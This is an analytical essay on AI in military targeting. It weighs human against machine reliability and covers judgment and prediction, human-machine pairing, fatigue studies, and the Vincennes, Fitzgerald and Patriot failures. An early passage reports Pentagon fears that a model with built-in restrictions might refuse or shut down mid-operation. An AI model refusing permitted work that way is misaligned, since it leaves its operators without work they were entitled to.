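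These are good examples of tasks for which people may be too slow. They are also the uncluttered, defensive kind that Ramos is willing to give to machines, and they don't show that a general-purpose model would do the job well. Older automatic defenses already work in similar conditions. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the Washington advocacy group ARI, argues that the urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into a wider range of situations than those earlier systems faced. Michael says that Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, and that he turned them down because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

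Amodei was mainly concerned about wrongful attacks, but the Pentagon worried more about missing attacks because a model with built-in restrictions might refuse to work in the middle of an operation. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March. In September an appeals court upheld the designation two to one, with the majority citing the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation in August as unlawful retaliation. Anthropic has since asked the appeals court to reconsider, and in November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case.

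### Objections that could expire

Amodei's objection would no longer apply if models became reliable enough, and Cummings's prohibition would end if researchers met her conditions. Both positions are therefore easy to test, but they are a weak basis for a lasting ban. *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that the pace of change is a major problem for any ban based on current technology.

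Ramos writes that in close ground combat AI "structurally cannot replace what a human can do". He argues that "AI computes; it does not judge", and he rejects the view that more data and computing power will close the gap.

That argument depends on what "judge" means. If it means understanding a scene as a person does, a machine might never judge and might still shoot fewer innocent people than soldiers do. If it means reaching the right decision about the child by the road, researchers can measure how often soldiers and machines do so, and machines could improve. Ramos needs the first meaning to argue that the machines' limitation is permanent, and the second to argue that it makes them less reliable.

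A better reason to expect a lasting gap is that the enemy adapts. Once fighters learn which patterns a machine looks for, they can avoid or fake them, so a machine trained on data from the last battle may make mistakes in the next. More data of the same kind would not fix this. But enemies also exploit human habits, including soldiers' reluctance to fire on civilians, so the gap would last only if people kept adjusting faster than machines and their engineers.

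### Fear and compassion as restraints

Arkin would leave anger and fear out of machines, but Human Rights Watch and other campaigners share Schneider's view that emotion can also prevent killing. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch argues that machines lack compassion and can't judge whether the risk to civilians is proportionate, as international law requires. Fear of killing a child may make a soldier wait for a better look, and fear of losing troops may keep a government from starting a war. Wareham also thinks that widespread use of autonomous weapons could make wars more likely.

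Pulse's *Are you ready for weapons that call their own shots?* retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former Ranger who wrote a book on autonomous weapons. Early in the war in Afghanistan, Rangers near the Pakistani border saw a young girl herding goats and carrying a radio, who was probably reporting their position to the Taliban. The laws of war allowed them to shoot her, but they held their fire.

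Here, unlike in Ramos's own story, the available information favored firing and people refused. A designer could respond by forbidding a machine to fire on children, if it could recognize them reliably, but the Rangers did not need anyone to have anticipated the situation.

One story can't show how often compassion has this effect, and the evidence on emotion in combat is mixed. Arkin's survey linked anger to mistreatment of civilians, but removing anger would not remove every cause of atrocity, because people can also carry out systematic killing calmly, as a routine. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on the ethics of autonomous weapons, points out that colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide involved systematic violence.

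Legal scholar Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealized soldier who sees accurately and thinks rationally. Ramos's account of his own order supports that objection. But human error doesn't show that machines are accurate. Replying to Heller, Marta Bo disputes the claim that autonomous weapons will reach unprecedented accuracy compared with people.

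## The case for dividing the work between machines and people

Both camps described so far compare the overall reliability of machines and soldiers. The third group gives no general answer. It would break a military job into smaller tasks and decide for each one whether a machine or a person should do it. The fullest version of this view comes from Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who writes about military technology.

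### Machines predict, people judge

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) splits a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information, so it covers recognizing a tank in a photograph as well as estimating where a missile will land. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome matters.

Suppose a machine gives a 90 percent chance that a truck is carrying rockets. Whether to strike depends on how much worse it would be to hit a civilian truck than to let a rocket truck go. If it is $k$ times worse, a strike prevents more harm than it risks only when the probability $p$ is high enough:

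$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

The commander should strike if $k = 4$, which sets the threshold at 80 percent, but hold fire if $k = 19$, which raises it to 95 percent. The machine's estimate is the same in both cases, and better image recognition would not help anyone choose $k$.

People can sometimes settle this in advance. If they can state exactly when to take each action, a machine can apply their decision to thousands of cases. But if the right action depends on details that nobody can list beforehand, someone has to judge each case. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this to medicine, where some diagnoses lead to one obvious treatment, while patients with diabetes or depression need different treatments. They sort tasks by the data available and the difficulty of the judgment:

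| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Automate: supply, administration | Risky to automate: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines together: intelligence, planning | People: strategy, command |

When a task has a clear goal but poor data, it can look easy to automate, but the machine may make wrong predictions and attack civilians or friendly troops. Goldfarb and Lindsay think that poor data and difficult judgment are both common in combat, so they expect armies to automate few combat tasks completely. They also expect the need for human judgment to grow as predictions become easier to produce, because officers have to decide what to do about each new one. They came to the same conclusion in a later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2021).

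This account gives judgment to people because the goals are theirs, but they may judge unreliably. A frightened soldier, for example, may apply an army's priorities badly. A machine could also turn some of this judgment into prediction by learning to predict what a commander would choose. But it would be copying choices made in past situations, and someone would have to decide whose choices to copy.

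### Why war is a bad setting for AI

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that the conditions that lead to war are mostly bad for AI because they make good data and agreed goals scarce. He argues that AI has succeeded mainly in business because laws, contracts and technical standards keep data comparable and make people's behavior predictable. A ride-sharing company, for example, can automate its routes and bills because it has standardized maps and records of earlier trips. In war, no authority enforces the rules, each side hides and fakes information, and even people on the same side disagree about their aims.

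His main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the system's software because he thought nobody could make that software trustworthy. Engineers would have to write it without knowing what the enemy's warheads and decoys looked like. They could not test it realistically, and it would have to work the first time. Military software usually became reliable through repairs in the field, and Parnas mentioned debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs. Parnas's objection has less force against systems that armies use repeatedly and correct between battles.

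Lindsay expects automation to work best in war where an army's own institutions, such as doctrine and standard procedures, make a task routine. That favors supply, personnel and medical work over combat.

### When a pair does better than either member

Many members of this group recommend pairing people with machines for tasks that suit neither completely. Paul Scharre, the former Ranger, calls this "centaur warfighting". *Conscientious Centaurs* quotes him as saying it would combine the "precision and reliability of automation" with human robustness and flexibility. An article in War on the Rocks suggests copying "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team.

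Marianne Bellotti, a software engineer at a defense company, argues in *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together* (2021) that people and machines make different kinds of mistakes, which is a reason to expect them to do well in pairs. In her example of a fleet of armored vehicles, software can predict which parts will fail. But if a part breaks unexpectedly and there is no spare, a mechanic is better at deciding whether another manufacturer's part will do.

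Suppose a person and a machine examine the same cases. When they agree, their shared answer stands, and when they disagree, the person chooses between the two answers. Writing $S$ for the success rate:

$$S_{\text{pair}} - S_{\text{machine}} = \text{share rightly overruled} - \text{share wrongly overruled}$$

$$S_{\text{pair}} - S_{\text{person}} = \text{share rightly accepted} - \text{share wrongly accepted}$$

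"Overruled" and "accepted" refer to the machine's answers when the human and the machine disagree. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that the pair outperforms both the human and the machine alone exactly when both differences are positive.

If a machine is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person in 80, and their errors are independent, both will be right in 72 cases, only the machine in 18, only the person in 8, and neither in 2. If the person always chose correctly between the two answers when they disagreed, the pair would be right in 98 cases. Choosing at random would lower that to 85, fewer than the machine gets right alone. To beat the machine, the person has to choose correctly in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements, or about 69 percent. If the person had also missed all ten cases that the machine missed, overruling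 the machine could never help.

Pairing therefore works only if the person and the machine make different errors, the person can tell when the machine is wrong, and there is enough time to act on that. Experience outside the military suggests that these conditions are hard to meet. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a 2024 review of 106 studies in which pairs did worse, on average, than the better of their two members alone, and beat both in only about 30 percent of cases.

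Campagner and colleagues examined seven medical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw a real or simulated AI's answer and then made a final decision. The doctor-AI pairs beat the doctors alone in all seven, but they beat both the doctors and the AI in only three. In those three, the doctors alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In a study of knee scans, the AI was right 80 percent of the time, the radiologists 76 percent and the pairs 77 percent. Campagner and colleagues suggest that a strong machine discourages people from correcting it, but the counts from the knee study fit better with the radiologists trusting themselves too much. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 440 times, and 238 of those answers were wrong.

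A human partner may add little to a very capable machine. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that pairing people with a machine works best only when the machine is good enough to help, but not so good that people's misuse of its advice outweighs what they contribute. Chess programs passed that upper limit long ago, so advanced chess, in which people play with computer help, is now a less encouraging example.

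People and machines may also fail on the same cases. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared forecasts by people and language models and found that their errors tended to overlap. Asking the models to look for things that others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it. Byun and Wilder also prove that overlapping errors matter much more when people don't know how accurate the machine is. Someone who knows its accuracy can benefit from any new information in its answer, but someone who doesn't can be sure of benefiting only if the overlap is small enough. Unfamiliar conditions create this uncertainty, so pairing people with machines may be hardest to get right in the situations where armies most want it.

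The second condition depends on training. Bellotti reports that senior intelligence analysts develop their judgment through many hours of dull data entry in junior jobs. If software takes over that work, the next generation of analysts may not know enough to catch the software's mistakes. People can also reject a machine's correct answer. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system on the *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew overrode it.

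When a situation is outside the range that engineers tested, a person can take over entirely only if they notice the change, can still do the job by hand and have time to start.

### A missile-defense battery and a checkpoint

If a successful system counts as proof that its task was stable, and a failed one as proof that it wasn't, Lindsay's theory can't be wrong. To avoid this, people have to assess the task before they see the results. Lindsay borrows eight conditions that favor machine learning from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. He applies them to war as a whole, which meets very few. Single tasks vary much more, as a battery that shoots down ballistic missiles and a checkpoint in an occupied town show:

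| Condition | Missile-defense battery | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Clear inputs and outputs | Yes: radar tracks in, launch decisions out | No: almost anything could matter |
| Many past examples | Some, from tests and simulation | Few good records |
| Clear goal and feedback | Yes: the missile gets through or it doesn't | Often no: soldiers may never learn who was in a car |
| No need for common sense | Mostly | No |
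| No need to explain decisions | Mostly, unless it hits an aircraft | No: a shooting may lead to an investigation |
| Tolerance for error | Some: a wasted interceptor is a small loss | Very little |
| Task changes slowly | Yes, until the enemy has new missiles or decoys | No: attackers adapt within weeks |
| No physical skill needed | Yes | No: soldiers search cars and calm crowds |

Suppose ten ballistic missiles approach a city together and the crew has 30 seconds to launch interceptors in time. If the crew judged each missile separately, they would have three seconds for each. Those who favor dividing the work think the machine should track the missiles, assign interceptors and fire. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how the Patriot system can already work in much this way, with a crew able to override it. Commanders use their judgment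 earlier, when they decide what to defend, which airspace to close to aircraft and when to allow automatic fire.

Aircraft need a different arrangement, because they may be friendly or civilian. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of 11 Patriot launches shot down friendly aircraft, according to Breaking Defense. One hit a British Tornado while the batteries were in automatic mode. The other hit a US Navy F-18 after the Army had taken steps to put people firmly in control. So besides the final decision, the crew needs a separate source of information, such as flight plans, and time to check it.

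At the checkpoint, soldiers have a report linking an attack to a white van, and a white van approaches. The data are sparse and the judgment is difficult, so a person should decide whether to shoot. A machine can still give that person more time. A camera 300 meters up the road adds 15 seconds of warning if the van is traveling at 20 meters per second. The soldiers can use those seconds to signal the driver, lower a barrier or take cover.

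The van example comes from the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, in which Michael Santoro, a professor of management, rejects this use of human judgment. He argues that engineers can model the van's timing and movements if they are regular enough to guide a soldier. If the situation is too new for the model, there is little reason to expect an exhausted soldier to do better. But a soldier can also get new information by waving at the driver and watching the response. A machine might learn to do this too, but that would be harder than recognizing a van.

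### What happens when there is no time to judge

Dividing the work helps only if people do their part, and speed may prevent that. Hill and Gerras expect overloaded commanders to approve whatever a machine proposes. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) go further and predict that AI will direct people.

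Recent operations give some support to dividing the work. The US military's Maven system combines intelligence and helps find targets. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed over two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. But the smaller team also has far fewer people to notice a mistake.

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that American forces struck 1,000 targets with Maven's help on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. One was an elementary school in Minab, where more than 150 people died, most of them children. The likely cause was outdated data, though Maven's exact role is still unclear. More time would not have helped a reviewer who had only the same data. In the same war, an analyst using AI wrongly reported that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The military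 discovered the error before boarding the ship, but its planes were already in the air.

Santoro accepts that approval at the last moment is unreliable but argues that people should exercise their judgment earlier. Commanders would decide in advance how to weigh missed threats against wrongful attacks, in effect choosing $k$ in the formula above. During the fighting, operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing each shot. What is known about Lavender, Israel's targeting system, may fit this argument. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, the most important human decision was the commanders' choice of those levels.

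Bellotti would add an "error budget", the number of errors a mission can absorb in a given period. An army should not use AI where the AI makes more errors than that. Operators could also use the budget to decide when to stop a system, provided they find out about its errors quickly, but finding out can take days after an airstrike.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also doubt that AI will make wars faster overall. An enemy who can't beat a machine at one problem will try to "change the problem", such as by using new tactics, false data or targets that are politically damaging to hit. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to make wars longer and less decisive. That would leave more time for judgment in the war as a whole, but not for a crew facing ten missiles.

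Santoro's reply also gives up the main benefit of pairing. If nobody checks individual decisions, a fast system is only as reliable as the machine and the rules people wrote for it, and those rules may not cover a situation nobody foresaw. This matters less for a battery that fires only at ballistic missiles, because its task is narrow. Drones attacking a crowded town are harder to deal with, because the defenders have seconds to respond and could mistake many things for a target.

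## How much fatigue, fear and distraction cost human operators

The machine's advantage in steadiness is only as large as the decline in people's performance when they are tired, frightened or distracted. Researchers have measured this decline in laboratories and field exercises since the Second World War, and accident investigators have reconstructed several military disasters minute by minute.

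### Long watches

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his best-known test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial one small step each second and had to respond when it occasionally jumped two steps. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and about 27 percent during the rest of the two-hour watch.

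Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review some 75 years of research on it in *The vigilance decrement*. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay special attention made no difference. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. An army with enough people can therefore recover much of the loss with breaks and shorter watches.

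A falling detection rate can have two causes, which *Beyond detection rate* warns that a single score hides. The watcher may have become worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or may need more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two by measuring sensitivity, written $d'$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of real targets that the watcher reports, $F$ is the share of harmless objects that the watcher wrongly reports, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a watcher starts with $H$ at 85 percent and $F$ at 5 percent, which gives a $d'$ of 2.68. Later $H$ falls to 73 percent. If $F$ has also fallen, to 2 percent, $d'$ is 2.67, so the watcher can tell targets from harmless objects about as well as before but has become more cautious about reporting. If $F$ is still 5 percent, $d'$ is 2.26, so the watcher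 has become worse at telling them apart.

Growing caution, unlike falling sensitivity, at least means fewer wrongful attacks. Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which of the two explains the decline. Klein and Feltmate add a third possibility, that people stop looking at the screen or start thinking about something else. They also note that many studies record very few false alarms, which makes the explanations hard to tell apart.

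Rare targets make people more reluctant to report anything. In a 1960s experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people looked for an oversized disk in rows of six. They found more of the targets, and raised more false alarms, when targets were common. For an operator watching an empty sea, targets are rare. Mackworth's 12-point drop can't be applied directly to drone pilots, though. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* notes that the size and speed of the decline depend on the demands of the task.

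### Sleep loss and stress in training

Soldiers in the field usually face several strains at once. In a study published in 2005, Harris Lieberman and colleagues tested elite US soldiers during 53 hours of simulated combat with very little sleep. *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress* reports that the soldiers' reaction time worsened by 20 percent and their performance on a timed memory task by 40 percent. It also reports a 37 percent drop in vigilance after 72 hours of Navy SEAL training.

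The soldiers in the 53-hour exercise were also hot, hungry and short of water, so the results don't isolate the effect of sleep loss. But *Understanding stressors in combination* cites a survival-training study in which going without sleep harmed thinking more than going without food did.

*Sleep in the United States Military* reports the most dramatic figures, which come from an artillery exercise in California. Crews lost 15 to 25 percent of their combat effectiveness for every hour of sleep they missed, and those sleeping four hours a night were only 15 percent effective. These figures are consistent only if each missed hour removes about 21 points of the original total, because losing a quarter of what remains for each of four missed hours would leave 32 percent. They also measure a crew's overall effectiveness, not how often it hits the wrong target.

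Fear can damage recognition even after people have rested. In a 2004 study, Charles Morgan and colleagues tested more than 500 US service members who had gone through mock prisoner-of-war camps. Each person faced one interrogator who used physical force and another who did not, for about 40 minutes each. A day after their release, the participants tried to pick out the interrogators. In live lineups, 62 percent correctly identified the interrogator who had not used force, but only 30 percent identified the one who had. This is strong evidence about remembering a face, but weaker evidence about recognizing an enemy vehicle that is still in view.

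Frightening exercises do not always lower test scores. In *Is conduct after capture training sufficiently stressful?*, soldiers' levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose during capture training, but their reaction times were no worse directly afterward. Instructors did see temporary mental lapses during the exercise, so the later test may have missed the worst of them.

Short sleep is common in the US military even outside combat. *Military Readiness* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most service members sleep six hours or less a night. GAO puts the average on surface warships at 5.25 hours. In an earlier GAO survey of Navy officers, 67 percent had slept five hours or less a day during their last deployment, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy needs to do a better job managing fatigue among sleep* (2021).

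For its 2024 report, GAO surveyed drone pilots, aircrew, mechanics, drivers and nuclear missile crews. Respondents described nearly hitting another aircraft and falling asleep on duty. Only 245 of the 1,720 people selected gave usable answers, and tired people may have been more willing to reply. The survey shows that fatigue affects this kind of work, but it doesn't measure how many more mistakes a tired drone crew makes.

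### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. The cruiser shot down the airliner about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes.

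The crew's first error was misidentifying the airliner. An operator selected it on a device that reads aircraft transponders, but did not adjust the range setting as the plane flew toward the ship. For almost 90 seconds the device kept receiving signals from the airfield, probably including one from a parked military aircraft. The operator reported an F-14 fighter, although the airliner transmitted only a civilian code. Another officer later jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge him.

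The second error concerned altitude. Reports to the captain were correct until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a sailor relaying information began to report that it was descending, and he was eventually shouting. The tapes show it climbing the whole time, to almost 13,000 feet when the ship fired. Several of the crew remembered a height of about 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through only as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

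Navy medical specialists blamed stress and the "scenario fulfillment" that Arkin warns of, since the sailor was sure he was watching an F-14. The investigators also suggested, more simply, that he confused range with altitude on his screen or that others mistook the ranges he read out for altitudes. The senior air-defense officer then passed the report to Rogers without checking the screen in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing.

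Commanders disagreed about how much this error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have determined Rogers's decision to fire. The aircraft had left a military airfield, was flying straight toward the ship and had not answered repeated warnings, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide.

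The crew of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, tracked the same aircraft, and the frigate's captain judged that it was not a threat. He considered the aircraft's course, the lack of fighter radar signals, and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. The contrast suggests that pressure contributed to the error on the *Vincennes*, but the two captains faced different decisions, because the *Sides* was not in the gun battle and the airliner was not heading for it.

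According to the Department of Defense, the ship's Aegis combat system tracked the plane accurately but could not identify its type. Two recent accounts get this wrong. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the plane as civilian, while Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, writes that it identified the plane as a fighter. The investigators believed that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. A machine using the same data would have avoided the altitude error. It might still have fired, depending on its rules, because the plane was in fact approaching the ship and had not answered warnings.

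### Two destroyers in 2017

Two collisions in peacetime allow a closer look at fatigue, since nobody was shooting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major accidents in the United States, describes the first in NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (2020). On June 16, the *Fitzgerald*'s crew loaded ammunition, then practiced helicopter and small-boat operations until 11 p.m. The officer in charge of the bridge had been up since 4 a.m., except for an hour's nap. The officer in charge of the combat information center, where sailors track other ships, had not rested at all. Events moved quickly after midnight:

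- **1:08 a.m.** The bridge officer saw two ships on radar, 12 nautical miles away. She couldn't get the radar to calculate their paths and did not ask the combat center for help.
- **About 1:20** A junior officer advised slowing down. The bridge officer thought this would make things worse. She also rejected a turn behind the ships because it would bring the destroyer closer to land, which was 8 miles away.
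- **1:22** The destroyer turned slightly to the right, for reasons the investigators could not establish. On its old course it would have passed half a mile ahead of the container ship.
- **About 1:29** The bridge officer realized that the ships would hit. She ordered a hard right turn, canceled it, and ordered a hard left turn at top speed.
- **1:30** The ships collided, and seven sailors died.

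Fatigue probably contributed to the USS Fitzgerald's 2017 collision. In the combat center, a supervisor had told a sailor who was falling asleep at a night-vision camera to stand up. But the bridge officer also broke a standing order to call the captain whenever another ship would pass within three miles, and she planned to tell him afterward. Sailors in the combat center used a cluttered radar when a better one was available. The Navy attributed the collision to "an accumulation of smaller errors over time", according to USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017).

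Radar software on another container ship nearby tracked the *Fitzgerald* continuously for the last 16 minutes before the collision. The officer on the *ACX Crystal* had similar software, but it didn't help him because he had to select which ships to track and never selected the destroyer.

Two months later, the destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew believed they had lost steering, but they had accidentally transferred control to another station, and the ship turned into the tanker's path. The bridge team had averaged 4.9 hours of rest, and one member had not slept at all, according to Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019). But NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* lists the probable cause as poor oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures,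 so a rested crew with the same training might have made the same mistake.

| Case | Fatigue, fear or distraction | Training and procedure | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | Expected an attack; a gun battle occupied the captain | Inexperienced officer in a key air-defense post; nobody checked the altitude | Large displays lacked altitude; operators had to adjust the transponder reader by hand |
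| *Fitzgerald* | Key officers had little or no sleep | Weak use of collision rules; little contact between bridge and combat center | Radar clutter; the ship did not broadcast its position |
| *McCain* | Bridge team short of sleep | Poor training; crew did not follow the emergency procedure for lost steering | Backup steering mode allowed an accidental transfer of control |

A machine that does not need sleep would avoid most of the problems in the first column. It could still have those in the other two, because people write its procedures and build its displays and controls.

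### When fear might help

Fear and other emotions might improve decisions by making people more alert or careful. The investigation of the *Vincennes* contains evidence of such caution. Rogers's air-defense officer wanted to fire when the airliner was 20 miles away, but Rogers waited because his electronic sensors had not confirmed that it was a fighter. The investigators took this as a sign that he understood how serious the consequences would be.

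But another fear pushed him toward firing. Iraqi missiles had hit the US frigate *Stark* in the same waters a year earlier, killing 37 sailors, and the investigators listed that attack among the influences on his decision. Fear therefore makes a person want more certainty before shooting when they are afraid of killing civilians, and less when they are afraid of being hit.

Kania's example of good judgment under stress is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American nuclear missiles was false. She attributes his decision to a guess and gut instinct, but also to his reasoning that a real attack would involve a massive salvo instead of a few missiles. The case shows that severe stress doesn't always ruin a decision, but a calmer person might have done just as well. A machine could also apply the same reasoning if somebody had programmed it in advance.

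The US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen in combat fired their weapons, but his figure is too doubtful to use as a human baseline. If it were true, reluctance to kill would affect soldiers' performance more than almost anything else measured here. Marshall said the figure came from interviews with infantry companies after battle. However, the historian Roger Spiller found no sign in 1988 that Marshall had systematically asked soldiers whether they fired, and Robert Engen later found that Canadian officers' wartime questionnaires did not support the claim.

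### What wears machines down

Machines don't get sleepy, but some of them get worse the longer they run. In February 1991 an American Patriot missile-defense battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's 1992 report on the failure traced it to the battery's clock. The computer counted tenths of a second, but it could store one-tenth only approximately in binary, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds on every count. There are 36,000 tenths of a second in an hour, so after $t$ hours the error was:

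$$\text{error} \approx 36{,}000 \times 0.000000095 \times t \approx 0.0034\,t \text{ seconds}$$

The battery had been running for about 100 hours, and its timing error had grown to roughly a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong part of the sky.

Restarting the computer would have reset the clock. The Army had warned users against very long runs without saying how long was too long, and corrected software arrived the day after the attack. A tired crew often knows it is tired, but this battery gave its crew no warning of the error. However, engineers could permanently fix the software with one correction, while nobody can eliminate the human need for sleep. Every Patriot running the same software for the same time would have had the same error, which makes this a common-cause failure.

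Hardware also degrades during use. Batteries drain, especially in the cold, lenses collect dust and ice, and vibration can knock a camera out of alignment. A drone that has to land every half hour can keep constant watch only if another takes its place. Maintenance crews deal with most of these problems, so how consistently a machine performs depends partly on mechanics who are themselves short of sleep. GAO included aircraft mechanics in its 2024 survey because fatigue was likely to affect them.

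### The errors that would remain

If a person's error rate is $e_{\text{rested}}$ when rested and $e_{\text{tired}}$ when tired, the share of the tired person's errors that rest would remove is:

$$1 - \frac{e_{\text{rested}}}{e_{\text{tired}}}$$

In Mackworth's test, people missed 15 percent of the jumps early on and 27 percent later, so the decline accounts for about 44 percent of the later misses. Rested people in a quiet room with nothing to fear would still have made the other 56 percent. Accident records give a lower figure. MarineLink's *Fatigue Cited as Cause of Transportation Accidents* (2002) reports that analyses of ship accidents found fatigue to be a cause in 16 percent of them, so removing fatigue would have left at least 84 percent.

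These two shares lead to very different conclusions in the invented comparison used earlier, in which a machine succeeds 95 percent of the time in familiar conditions and 50 percent in unfamiliar ones:

| Share of the person's errors due to fatigue | Person's success, familiar | Person's success, unfamiliar | Machine ahead until this share of cases is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 70% | 33% |
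| 16 percent | 82% | 64% | 47% |
| 44 percent | 73% | 46% | Always ahead |

Neither share was measured in combat. The accident figure is old, mixes rested crews with tired ones, and depends on investigators noticing fatigue. Mackworth's figure comes from a dull task with no sleep loss, and counts only missed signals. Neither includes fear, and field studies rarely separate its effect from those of heat, hunger and lack of sleep. There is no good measurement of how much fatigue or fear increases wrongful attacks, the error that matters most in Arkin's argument.

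Much of the remaining human error comes from how people work together. The NTSB cites an estimate that poor communication plays a part in 60 percent of the marine accidents that investigators blame on operators. Replacing a crew member with a machine removes some of the communication between people, but someone still has to give the machine orders and understand its reports.

Armed forces can also reduce fatigue in human crews by adding members and protecting their sleep, and each improvement shrinks the machine's advantage. Progress has been slow. Sailors told the Navy in 2022 that heavy workloads and uncomfortable mattresses were the main causes of their poor sleep. According to GAO, as of January 2026 the Navy had put one office in charge of the problem and expected to have a plan by September 2027 for funding and carrying out a solution.

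## How machines and people perform in unfamiliar situations

Machines avoid the errors that fatigue causes, but a program can lose much of its accuracy when its camera images no longer resemble the ones it was trained on. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, a machine's success rate fell from 95 to 50 percent in unfamiliar conditions. Some American target-recognition programs have done worse. Yet when the US Air Force gave people and software the same unfamiliar planning problems in 2025, the best software did far better than the people.

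### Why learned systems fail outside their training data

Engineers train an image-recognition program on labeled pictures. In symbols, they look for the program $f$ with the smallest average error on the $n$ pictures they have:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{error}\bigl(f(x_i),\, y_i\bigr)$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture and $y_i$ is its correct label. Pictures outside the collection don't appear in the sum. If every tank in the collection stands on brown ground, a program that relies partly on brown ground can score as well as one that relies only on the shape of the tank. The problem will show when the program is first given a picture of a tank in snow. Testing it on more pictures from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because those tanks also stand on brown ground.

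Models in Maven, the American targeting system, succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan but only 30 percent in the Philippines, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven. People in Afghanistan had walked across dusty yellow ground, while people in the Philippines walked in front of thick green jungle.

A program's stated confidence often gives no warning of such a failure. Consider a toy program that tells tanks from cars by length alone. Its training pictures contain cars about 4 meters long and tanks about 7 meters long, and training has put the dividing line halfway between them, at 5.5 meters. For an object of length $L$, the program reports this confidence that it is a tank:

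$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(L-5.5)}}$$

The formula gives a 7-meter tank a 95 percent probability of being a tank and a 4-meter car a 5 percent probability, which is sensible. But it gives a 12-meter bus, which is unlike anything in the training pictures, a 99.9998 percent probability. This is because the formula uses an object's distance from the dividing line, and the bus is farther from it than any tank. The formula doesn't account for how many similar objects the training pictures contained.

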